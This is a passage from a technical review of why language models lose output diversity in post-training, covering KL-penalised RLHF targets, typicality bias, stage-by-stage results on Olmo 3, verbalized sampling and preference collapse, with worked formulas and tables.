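At β = 0.1, the target almost eliminates the bad response and keeps both good ones. At β = 0.01, it almost eliminates B as well, although the Bradley–Terry formula implies that raters would prefer A to B only 52% of the time.

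At β = 1, a policy that always gives response A scores 0.31 on the objective, below the unchanged reference model's 0.77. At β = 0.01, always giving A scores 0.993, while dropping C and keeping A and B in their original proportions scores 0.960. With such a small β, a collapsed policy is close to the optimum, so better optimisation would not restore the lost variety.

The value of β matters only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten.

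### Small reward gaps and ties

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that solving the objective correctly often leads naturally to a loss of diversity. They repeated the textbook experiment with a more flexible model, which had a separate adjustable probability for each possible outcome. This model matched a target with several peaks well under both reverse and forward KL. They consider large language models similarly flexible, so they look for the cause of collapse in the shape of the target.

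Comparing two responses, a and b, reveals that shape, because Z cancels out:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(πref(a)/πref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one 1.1 times as likely as the other at β = 1, 2.7 times at β = 0.1, 148 times at β = 0.02 (InstructGPT's default) and about 22,000 times at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor is about 10⁴³. The gap could come from noise in the reward model or from typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. Reward model scores rarely tie exactly, so this amplification matters for most preference training.

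The three-response example exaggerates the collapse because real prompts have a vast number of possible responses, and even the best wording may be extremely unlikely under the reference model. Many slightly worse wordings can therefore keep a large combined probability. But the same formula applies to groups of responses with equal rewards, using each group's total probability under the reference model. If every joke about a police report scores 0.1 more than every joke about therapy, a small β can almost eliminate the therapy jokes while keeping many wordings of the police joke.

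In RLVR, by contrast, every correct answer usually receives the same reward. The reward term in the formula is then zero, so correct answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If A and B both had a reward of 1.0 in the example, lowering β would make C less likely, but A would always be 1.67 times as likely as B. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a response that started 15 times as likely as an equally good alternative remained 15 times as likely after training.

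GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, because they call a solution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. But it is not an alignment tax, because the exact solution makes every correct answer more likely than it was under the reference model, by the same factor. Pass@k therefore cannot fall for any k. The drops in pass@k and in variety among correct answers in RLVR experiments must have another cause.

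When responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which of them dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 tokens with two high-reward modes. The more familiar mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while the better one had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The target gives them equal probability when:

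1.0 − 0.75 = β × (5.95 − 4.05)

This gives β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation the two modes swapped rank between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. According to the formula, the familiar mode is 1.3 times as likely as the better one at β = 0.15, but the better one is 1.8 times as likely at 0.10 and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01.

A developer could try to preserve both modes by choosing β carefully, but a training run normally uses the same β for every prompt. A value that balances two good responses to one prompt may not do so for another prompt. Raising β for all prompts keeps more of the reference model's variety, including its bad responses.

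### Replacing the penalty with forward KL

If reverse KL neglects rare responses, an obvious remedy is to use KL(πref ‖ π) as the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the optimum to:

π(y) = β · πref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes the reference model gives nonzero probability to a response with the highest reward. The table shows how the two penalties affect the three-response example.

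| β | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 1 | Forward KL | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | Reverse KL | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.01 | Forward KL | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

At β = 0.01, B appears about once in 35 samples under a forward KL penalty, compared with once in 37,000 under the reverse penalty. As β approaches zero, B's probability falls in proportion to β under the forward penalty but exponentially under the reverse penalty. The forward penalty still does not guarantee good coverage, since A has 97% of the probability at β = 0.01, and it leaves the proportions of equally rewarded answers unchanged.

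The direction of the penalty therefore matters more than GX-Chen and colleagues first suggested, when they wrote that coverage depends primarily on other factors. The abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, as presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives the penalty a larger role by describing its type as one of the factors that determine the target's shape. It still reports that either type often leads to a concentrated target.

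Training with a forward KL penalty is also different from minimising the forward KL to π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Minimising the forward KL to π* would mean fine-tuning on samples from π*, which are generally impractical to obtain. Fine-tuning a model on its own highest-scoring responses can be seen as an approximation of this.

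An entropy bonus, which directly rewards the policy for being random, has a similar limitation. If it replaces the KL penalty and has weight η, the target distribution is proportional to exp(r(y)/η), so a small reward gap can still produce a very large gap in probability.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

The same target distribution can support a more favourable view of the KL penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) first point out that if training only maximises reward, and one response has the highest reward, the best policy produces that response every time. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would prevent this. Even if raters are right that one coffee joke is the best, users do not want a model that tells only that joke.

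They argue that with the penalty, RLHF becomes a form of Bayesian inference, which updates prior beliefs using evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior, or updated distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence and rescales the result, as the formula for π* does. In the three-response example, the evidence favours A over C by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

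Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty explains how RLHF preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to explain why diversity collapses. The conclusions are compatible, because a posterior can preserve most of the prior's variety or almost none, depending on the strength of the evidence. The practical disagreement is whether developers set β high enough, relative to the reward gaps, to keep good responses likely.

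Korbak and colleagues are right that a penalty is better for diversity than no penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that when all correct answers earn the same reward and there is no penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, even one that always gives the same answer. Adding any penalty, however small, gives the objective a single best solution. As β approaches zero, that solution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

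Wang and colleagues explain why this protection sometimes reduces accuracy. In their path-finding problem, the penalty prevents a valid step that is rare in the base model from disappearing, but also from becoming common. The penalty is therefore more helpful when the base model is already good at the task.

The penalty does not rule out mode collapse, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) concludes that it does. The paper proves that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy at any β above zero. The proof is correct, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. At β = 0.01, response C has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is above zero but so small that no user would ever see the response.

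The Bayesian view offers little guidance on how to set β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It is mainly useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. A model can lose diversity because its target is too narrow or because training fails to approximate a broader target.

### When training misses its target

Language models may be less flexible than the model in GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation. A language model writes one token at a time, so to match π*, its probabilities at each step must reflect how much reward every possible continuation is likely to bring. This is easy when the answer is a single digit. In a long mathematical argument, the probabilities for the first line would already have to reflect how likely each approach is to succeed. Dymetman cites theoretical results showing that no standard language model can match the filtered model exactly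 for some simple checks on whether an answer is valid.

Dymetman illustrates the problem with a model small enough to analyse exactly. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, and the base model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. During training, the model conditions each token only on the previous one, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. The model can guarantee a valid sequence only by making the middle token predictable as well, for example by repeating one token throughout. The table shows what the trained model produces.

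| β | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

In the filtered model, the six valid sequences that do not repeat a single token have a combined probability of about 49%. The trained model drops them because it cannot produce them reliably. This is standard mode-seeking, and the usual explanation of mode collapse is correct here because the model is too limited to match its target.

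Dymetman stresses that the same limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model. Minimising the forward KL from the filtered model gives better coverage, but only 39% of the resulting sequences are valid, barely more than in the base model. A user who needs valid answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed model. In this example, the model is too limited to be both varied and reliable, and the choice of divergence only determines which of the two is lost.

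Work on distilling large models into smaller ones suggests that these limits matter. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites a result that forward and reverse KL reach the same solution after enough optimisation, but cautions that this requires a sufficiently capable model and exact optimisation, which are rare in practice. The strength of mode-seeking also depends on the target. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), reverse KL behaves like forward KL when the target is nearly flat.

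Training can miss the target even when the model could represent it. Dymetman also tried a version that conditioned on both earlier tokens, so it could represent the filtered model. Gradient-based training from the base model still collapsed when β was small, possibly because training reinforces the responses a model already produces often. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) also describes this feedback effect in image generators.

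An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows the gap between the exact solution and real training. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. Under the exact solution, the two answers keep their original proportions. However, in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which was already more likely. The exact solution could explain this only if the original proportions were extremely uneven. An inability to learn to give both answers doesn't explain it either, because the same model often gave them about equally when the researchers adjusted the rewards with their own method, MARA.

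Collapse that spreads from one question to another is further evidence of imperfect training. The exact solution treats each prompt separately, but a real model shares weights across prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, during reinforcement learning, models gave fewer different answers than the base model even to questions they had not yet solved. With the same number of samples, they eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the base model. If each question had been trained independently, the trained models should never have done worse than the base model.

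The code may also optimise something other than the stated objective. Calculating the exact KL divergence over all possible long responses is impractical, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines several common estimators. If a program adds the log ratio log π − log πref directly to the loss, the gradient of that term averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. GRPO usually adds a different estimate to the loss, whose gradient corresponds to a forward KL for each token.

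Shah and colleagues found that training with GRPO's usual estimate was stable but less effective than with a correct gradient. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the correct gradient produced average relative improvements of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests. Experiments that vary β with GRPO's usual code therefore do not cleanly test the theory behind π*.

Raising β should restore diversity if training reaches the exact solution, so imperfect training may also explain why it did not do so in Kirk and colleagues' experiment.

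The two causes of collapse need different remedies. If the target itself is too narrow, more accurate training makes the collapse worse, and the developer needs to change β or the rewards. If the target is broad but training fails to reach it, the developer needs a better training method or a more capable model. For RLVR with equal rewards, the evidence points mainly to imperfect training. For preference training, small differences in reward make a narrow target likely whenever β is small, but training may stop long before the policy reaches it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model.

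GX-Chen and colleagues' own test with a reward model suggests that training can stop well before a model's answers become as narrow as the objective's exact solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from real chatbot conversations, using ordinary reinforcement learning. On a separate set of creative prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO and to 3.88 with a similar algorithm, but both drops were well within the margin of error. Diversity measured by embedding distance fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while diversity of wording rose. If β was as small as in their other experiments, the exact solution would probably have been much narrower.

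## Narrowing caused by training data and training stages

The formula for the target distribution takes the rewards and the reference model as given, but people's judgements determine the rewards, and the SFT examples shape the reference model. If either the judgements or the examples favour a few familiar responses, the trained model will probably favour them too, even if training works perfectly.

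### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) attribute mode collapse to typicality bias, raters' preference for the more familiar of two equally good responses. Such a bias is plausible because psychological research has found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge easy-to-read text as more truthful.

They write the reward as:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log πref(y)

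Here r_true is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The logarithm of the response's probability under a pretrained model serves as a measure of familiarity. Substituting this reward into the formula for the target distribution gives:

π*(y) ∝ πref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good responses, so only the power affects their relative proportions. Without any bias the power is 1, and the responses keep their original proportions. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which increases the share of responses that were already common.

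To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It contained 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response that a pretrained model found more probable tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more probable than the other in its pair had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

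Suppose a reference model produces one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to that power gives 0.033 and 0.0022, which become 94% and 6% when rescaled to sum to 100%.

That example probably exaggerates the effect, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, whereas the estimates of α use the average per token. If raters respond to the average, α must be divided by the number of tokens before the power is calculated. For two jokes of 15 tokens each, the power then falls to 1.38 and the split becomes 64/36. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the split stays very close to 60/40.

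The bias can still have a large effect when one response is clearly more typical than the other. In the HelpSteer data, a difference of one standard deviation in average log probability corresponds to about 0.35 reward points. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the more typical response rather than the other by 33.

### Is a probable response a familiar one?

Equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both easier for a language model to predict and more helpful to a reader. The HelpSteer analysis does not control for clarity, length or level of detail, so part of the bias it estimates may be raters' sound preference for better answers.

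A check on four other preference datasets provides weaker evidence, because most have no separate ratings for correctness. Across five pretrained models, the preferred response was more probable in 51.6–61.7% of pairs. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the lowest figure could be due to chance. GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, so that result is weak evidence about human preferences. West and Potts' poetry contests give some independent support, since readers' overall preferences were almost uncorrelated with originality.

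The stories that chat models write are harder to explain by typicality. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts were bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half mentioned a lighthouse.

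These words are rare in human writing. "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but only 2.7 times in contemporary novels and 4.0 times in the fiction used to pretrain Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model family. If training only amplified what was common in pretraining, the hero would more likely have a common name. However, Hamilton and Mimno counted words across whole collections of text, not in what a pretrained model writes when asked for a story. Having Olmo 3's pretrained version write the same stories would show whether it already used "Elias" often.

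The words are more frequent in the data for later training stages, appearing in 3.0% of the stories in Olmo 3's SFT data, 8.0% of those in its DPO data and 10.9% of those in its reinforcement learning data. Fewer than 4% of all these stories combined contain any of the words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but did not test, that alignment teaches models to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, both common in the training stories, and so leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. They counted only the preferred responses in the DPO data, so their figures don't show whether raters chose lighthouses over the alternatives.

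Zhang and colleagues did not run the most direct test of typicality bias, which would be to remove it from a preference dataset, retrain a model and see whether diversity returns. Their evidence makes it likely that the bias exists and contributes to mode collapse, but not that it is the main cause.

### The Olmo 3 study

Much of the loss of diversity can happen before a model is trained on preference data, so that data cannot be the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 write poems, diversity, measured by embedding distance, fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT accounts for 71% of the total drop.

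*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where diversity disappears. The researchers tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, all built from the same pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. The Think versions write out their reasoning before answering. In SFT they learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct versions answer directly and learned from about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Six RL-Zero versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

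The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, programming, fiction and contested questions of value. Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and the researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
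|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods but lost diversity at different stages, so the choice of method alone does not determine where the loss happens. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the pretrained model. That Think model had only 38% of the original diversity left, and a second round of SFT on broader data raised this to 62%.

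SFT can therefore increase diversity as well as reduce it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, explain why. They measure the collision probability, which is the chance that two responses to the same prompt coincide, and compare the model's value with that of the data it should imitate. If the data split evenly between two jokes, a model with a 90/10 split has 1.64 times the data's collision probability. They prove that the gap between the two values has a limit:

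|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Here C is the collision probability, p is the data distribution and q is the model. A divergence of 0.01, for example, allows a gap of at most 0.1. SFT minimises this divergence, so with enough data and a capable model, the model's diversity must approach that of the data.

Training on too little data can leave a model either less varied or more varied than the data. Suppose the data are evenly split, but one training run learns a 60/40 split and another learns 40/60. The runs are right on average, but each has a collision probability (the chance that two samples match) of 0.52 instead of 0.5. A starting model that spreads its probability too widely pushes the collision probability down instead. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models began with collision probabilities typically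 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the survey data, and with enough data all four came close to the human level. On human solutions to programming problems, some models started out too varied and others too repetitive, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

By this account, Olmo 3's Think models lost diversity in SFT because they successfully copied narrow data. That is plausible, but Karouzos and colleagues did not compare how varied the two SFT datasets were.

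The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity, but most of them learned little. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they got 50–61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. One RL-Zero code model, trained for longer, improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on the programming test HumanEval. Its correct programs had an embedding distance of only 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the pretrained model, though the pretrained model solved so few problems that its figure is unreliable. These results are only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity when it teaches a model a lot.

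The study did not isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two SFT datasets also differ in content. One consists of reasoning, while the other omits reasoning and adds examples of calling external functions. The loss of variety from DPO depends on how much variety remained after SFT, so comparing these losses is not a fair test of the two DPO datasets. All the models are the same size and come from one family.

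Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that training data determine when diversity falls but not its final level, because Think and Instruct ended with similar diversity. Two model lines are too few to establish that the final level doesn't depend on the data, especially when one starts from the other's first stage.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. The table compares the pretrained model with the finished Instruct model on four of these tasks, including MBPP, another programming test. The last column divides the drop in diversity among correct answers by the drop among all answers.

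| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On IFEval, where many texts can satisfy the same instructions, nearly all of the loss comes from narrowing among good responses. On HumanEval, almost all of it comes from removing broken programs. For MBPP, the paper's text gives the share due to narrowing as 38%, but that seems to be the share due to removing wrong answers, since the figures in its table give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think.

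The comparison may understate the narrowing, because the pretrained model's correct answers come mostly from easier problems. These may have fewer good solutions, which would make its correct answers look less varied than they would be on the full set.

Variety among correct answers also seems to make majority voting more useful. An RL-Zero model and a Think model that had to answer without reasoning both scored about 49% on a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

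Stories and questions about values have no answer key, so this method cannot break down their loss of diversity. For fiction, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both finished models, while a judge model preferred their stories to the pretrained model's 97% of the time. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, both models kept 22% of the original diversity. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, but the measure cannot distinguish a range of viewpoints from incoherence.

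### Why studies blame different stages

Liu attributes the loss to DPO rather than SFT. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group was 0.0% for the pretrained model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. This measure detects only complete collapse, so a model that went from ten different answers per question to two would still score zero.

The choice of measure probably explains some of the disagreement about Tülu 3, though the models and tasks also differ. Liu found a single-group rate of only 0.5% in the 8-billion-parameter version and called the tax minimal, whereas the 70-billion-parameter version lost about three-quarters of its diversity on poems. Average token uncertainty also fell more during DPO (from 1.06 to 0.78) than during SFT (from 1.18 to 1.06), so the measure is not the only reason that Liu's results point to DPO.

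*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures both token uncertainty and variety in whole responses after each step of a controlled training pipeline, because the two can change separately. Suppose one model chooses evenly between "Time is" and "Time resembles" but always finishes the metaphor with a river. Another always begins with "Time is a" and then chooses evenly between "river" and "thief". Both make one uncertain choice, but only the second produces different ideas.

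For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) traces the loss of diversity to SFT. As success on the first attempt improves, pass@k falls quickly and does not recover during later reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Skobelev and colleagues' proof. If a dataset shows only one solution to each problem, a model that copies it faithfully will also tend to give one solution. For stories, however, Karouzos and colleagues cite work that found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO. The stage responsible probably varies by model and task.

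### Chat templates and the dynamics of DPO

A chat template is the fixed text that surrounds each message to a chat model, such as a marker that opens the user's turn. Zhang et al. and Karouzos et al. both cite a finding by Yun et al. that these templates reduce diversity. A likely reason is that every SFT example has the same markers, so the model learns to associate them with the style of those examples. If so, the same model might write more varied text without the markers.

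DPO can also shift probability in unintended ways. Its loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall even if both become less likely. Suppose each starts at 10%, and training lowers the preferred response to 8% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred response is now eight times as likely as the rejected one, but 11% of the probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. Karouzos and colleagues cite research on this effect, known as likelihood displacement, and on an imbalance in DPO's gradients that lowers the probability of rejected responses too strongly. Neither effect necessarily reduces diversity, because the displaced probability could go to many responses or only a few.

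They also argue that the loss during DPO in the Think line was small because, once a model has collapsed, the preferred and rejected responses both lie near its most common answer, so training has little effect. But DPO usually takes its pairs from a fixed dataset, which does not depend on how far the model has collapsed. A simpler explanation is that SFT had left little variety to remove.

### Is the lost variety erased or hidden?

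Like a lost skill, lost variety may be forgotten or only suppressed, and a different prompt can help to show which.

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt called verbalized sampling, which asks for several responses together with their probabilities. They assume that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set. A program can then pick from the set according to the stated probabilities. They prove that such a reply could reproduce the pretrained model's distribution if the stated probabilities were right, but how close real models come can be determined only by experiment.

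The table gives results for three creative tasks. The first three rows show diversity measured by embedding distance, in per cent, averaged over several models. The last three show human ratings of how different pairs of responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
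| Stories (%) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes (%) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems (rating) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories (rating) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes (rating) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list without probabilities produced about 90% of the gain on both measures. For stories, human raters saw almost no benefit from such a list, so the gain seems to have come from asking for probabilities.

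The embedding scores are a poor measure of how many different responses a model can produce. The researchers collected 30 responses per prompt in six batches of five. If all six batches had contained the same five jokes, the average distance between pairs of responses would have been only 17% lower than the average between those five jokes.

A test on questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, is more informative. In 100 answers per question, separate requests produced 10% of the known correct answers, ordinary lists 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. The share of answers that were correct fell only from 100% to 96%.

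The strongest evidence that variety survives preference training comes from Tülu 3. After DPO, the 70-billion-parameter model kept 23.8% of the pretrained model's diversity on poems with ordinary prompting and 66.8% with verbalized sampling, which therefore recovered about 56% of the lost diversity. These results cover one model and one task, and some of the pretrained model's variety may have come from bad poems.

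Verbalized sampling takes more time and computing than a single response, and very long lists reduce quality. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and the basic version of the method reduced quality more in the smaller models. Each item in a list depends on those before it, so the items are not independent attempts. The method changes only the prompt, so an ordinary request for a single joke still gets the usual one.

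Karouzos and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing only how people use a finished model. Their test was much narrower than this claim. They made the Think models answer immediately by supplying an empty reasoning section, but never asked for varied answers.

They report that this recovered no diversity, yet their table shows increases on all three summarisation tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the pretrained model's 0.35. But quality fell sharply. A judge model preferred the summaries to human-written ones in 13% of cases, down from 38%, so much of the added variety may have come from poor summaries. The experiment supports the claim that removing written reasoning does not reliably restore useful variety, but it does not show that a prompt such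 as verbalized sampling would fail.

The two studies tested different models with different interventions, so their conclusions conflict less than they appear to. For creative writing, the Tülu 3 result suggests that a good part of the lost diversity is hidden rather than erased. It is less clear whether this also holds for mathematics and code. Skobelev and colleagues retrained a collapsed model on varied human data, but this cannot settle the question because the new data may have taught the model variety again. A better test would be to use verbalized sampling on every version of Olmo 3 and count only the correct answers, to show how much useful variety survives each stage of training.

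## How optimisation amplifies majority preferences

Training can drop alternative jokes, stories or solutions. When raters disagree because they want different things, the same mathematics determines whose preferences the model follows.

### From a narrow majority to near-certainty

Suppose a share p of raters prefer response a to response b. A reward model that fits those comparisons exactly under the Bradley–Terry formula gives the two responses a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). If the reference model is equally likely to produce either, the formula for the target distribution becomes:

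π*(a)/π*(b) = exp(ln(p/(1 − p))/β) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

At β = 1, the optimal model reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1, it raises the odds to the tenth power, so a 60/40 split, with odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes 58 to 1, or about 98/2. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the minority's preferred response.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
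| 60/40 | 40% | 1.7% | about 10⁻¹⁶% |
| 80/20 | 20% | 0.0001% | about 10⁻⁵⁸% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and report that β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards reproduced those shares and the reference model gave all four answers equal probability, a model trained at β = 0.1 would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

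These figures describe the exact solution, and training may stop well short of it, as GX-Chen and colleagues' test with a reward model suggested. The figures also depend on the rewards keeping their Bradley–Terry scale. Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same p. A value of 0.6 could mean that 60% of people always prefer a, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks a six times out of ten.

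### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the near-disappearance of minority preferences. They treat a small β as one source of bias, but their main concern is the reference model. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B but the reference model produces A only 1% of the time, the trained model produces A 1.5% of the time, so the majority's preferred response remains rare. A small β always favours the response that more raters prefer, but the reference model can favour either response.

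This bias remains even with a perfect reward model. Stopping training early reduces it but does not remove it, because the target is biased. Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the reference model does not remove it either.

Xiao and colleagues tested how strongly reference models favour one response over another by sampling pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the two probabilities in each pair. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that length causes this, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. Ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make a response about a thousand times less likely.

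That explanation weakens the evidence for collapse. A long response has a low probability partly because the same opinion can be worded in many ways. A model could generate essays for each side of a question equally often and still give two particular essays very different probabilities. A better test would add up the probabilities of all the responses that express each opinion.

### Preference matching

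Xiao and colleagues' remedy is preference matching, which changes the objective so that its optimum reproduces the reward model's preference probabilities:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(r(y)) over all responses. To find an objective with this solution, they replace the KL penalty with an unknown function R of the policy's own probabilities. For responses with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the policy should maximise:

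Σ πᵢ · (rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), with the πᵢ adding up to 1

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative must be the same for every response:

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ · R′(πᵢ) = constant

The desired solution has rᵢ = ln πᵢ + ln Z. Substituting that in, and noticing that R + πR′ is the derivative of πR, gives:

(πR)′ = −ln π + constant

Integrating and dividing by π yields R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π. The two constants contribute a fixed amount to the total whatever the policy is, so only −ln π matters. Its average is the policy's entropy, and the objective becomes:

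maximise E[r(y)] + entropy of π

If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the reward gap is 0.405. When the objective is expected reward plus entropy, giving A 60% of the time scores 0.916, compared with 0.896 for an even split and 0.495 for giving A 98% of the time. The optimum matches the raters' proportions only if the entropy term has a weight of exactly 1, since any other weight sharpens or flattens them.

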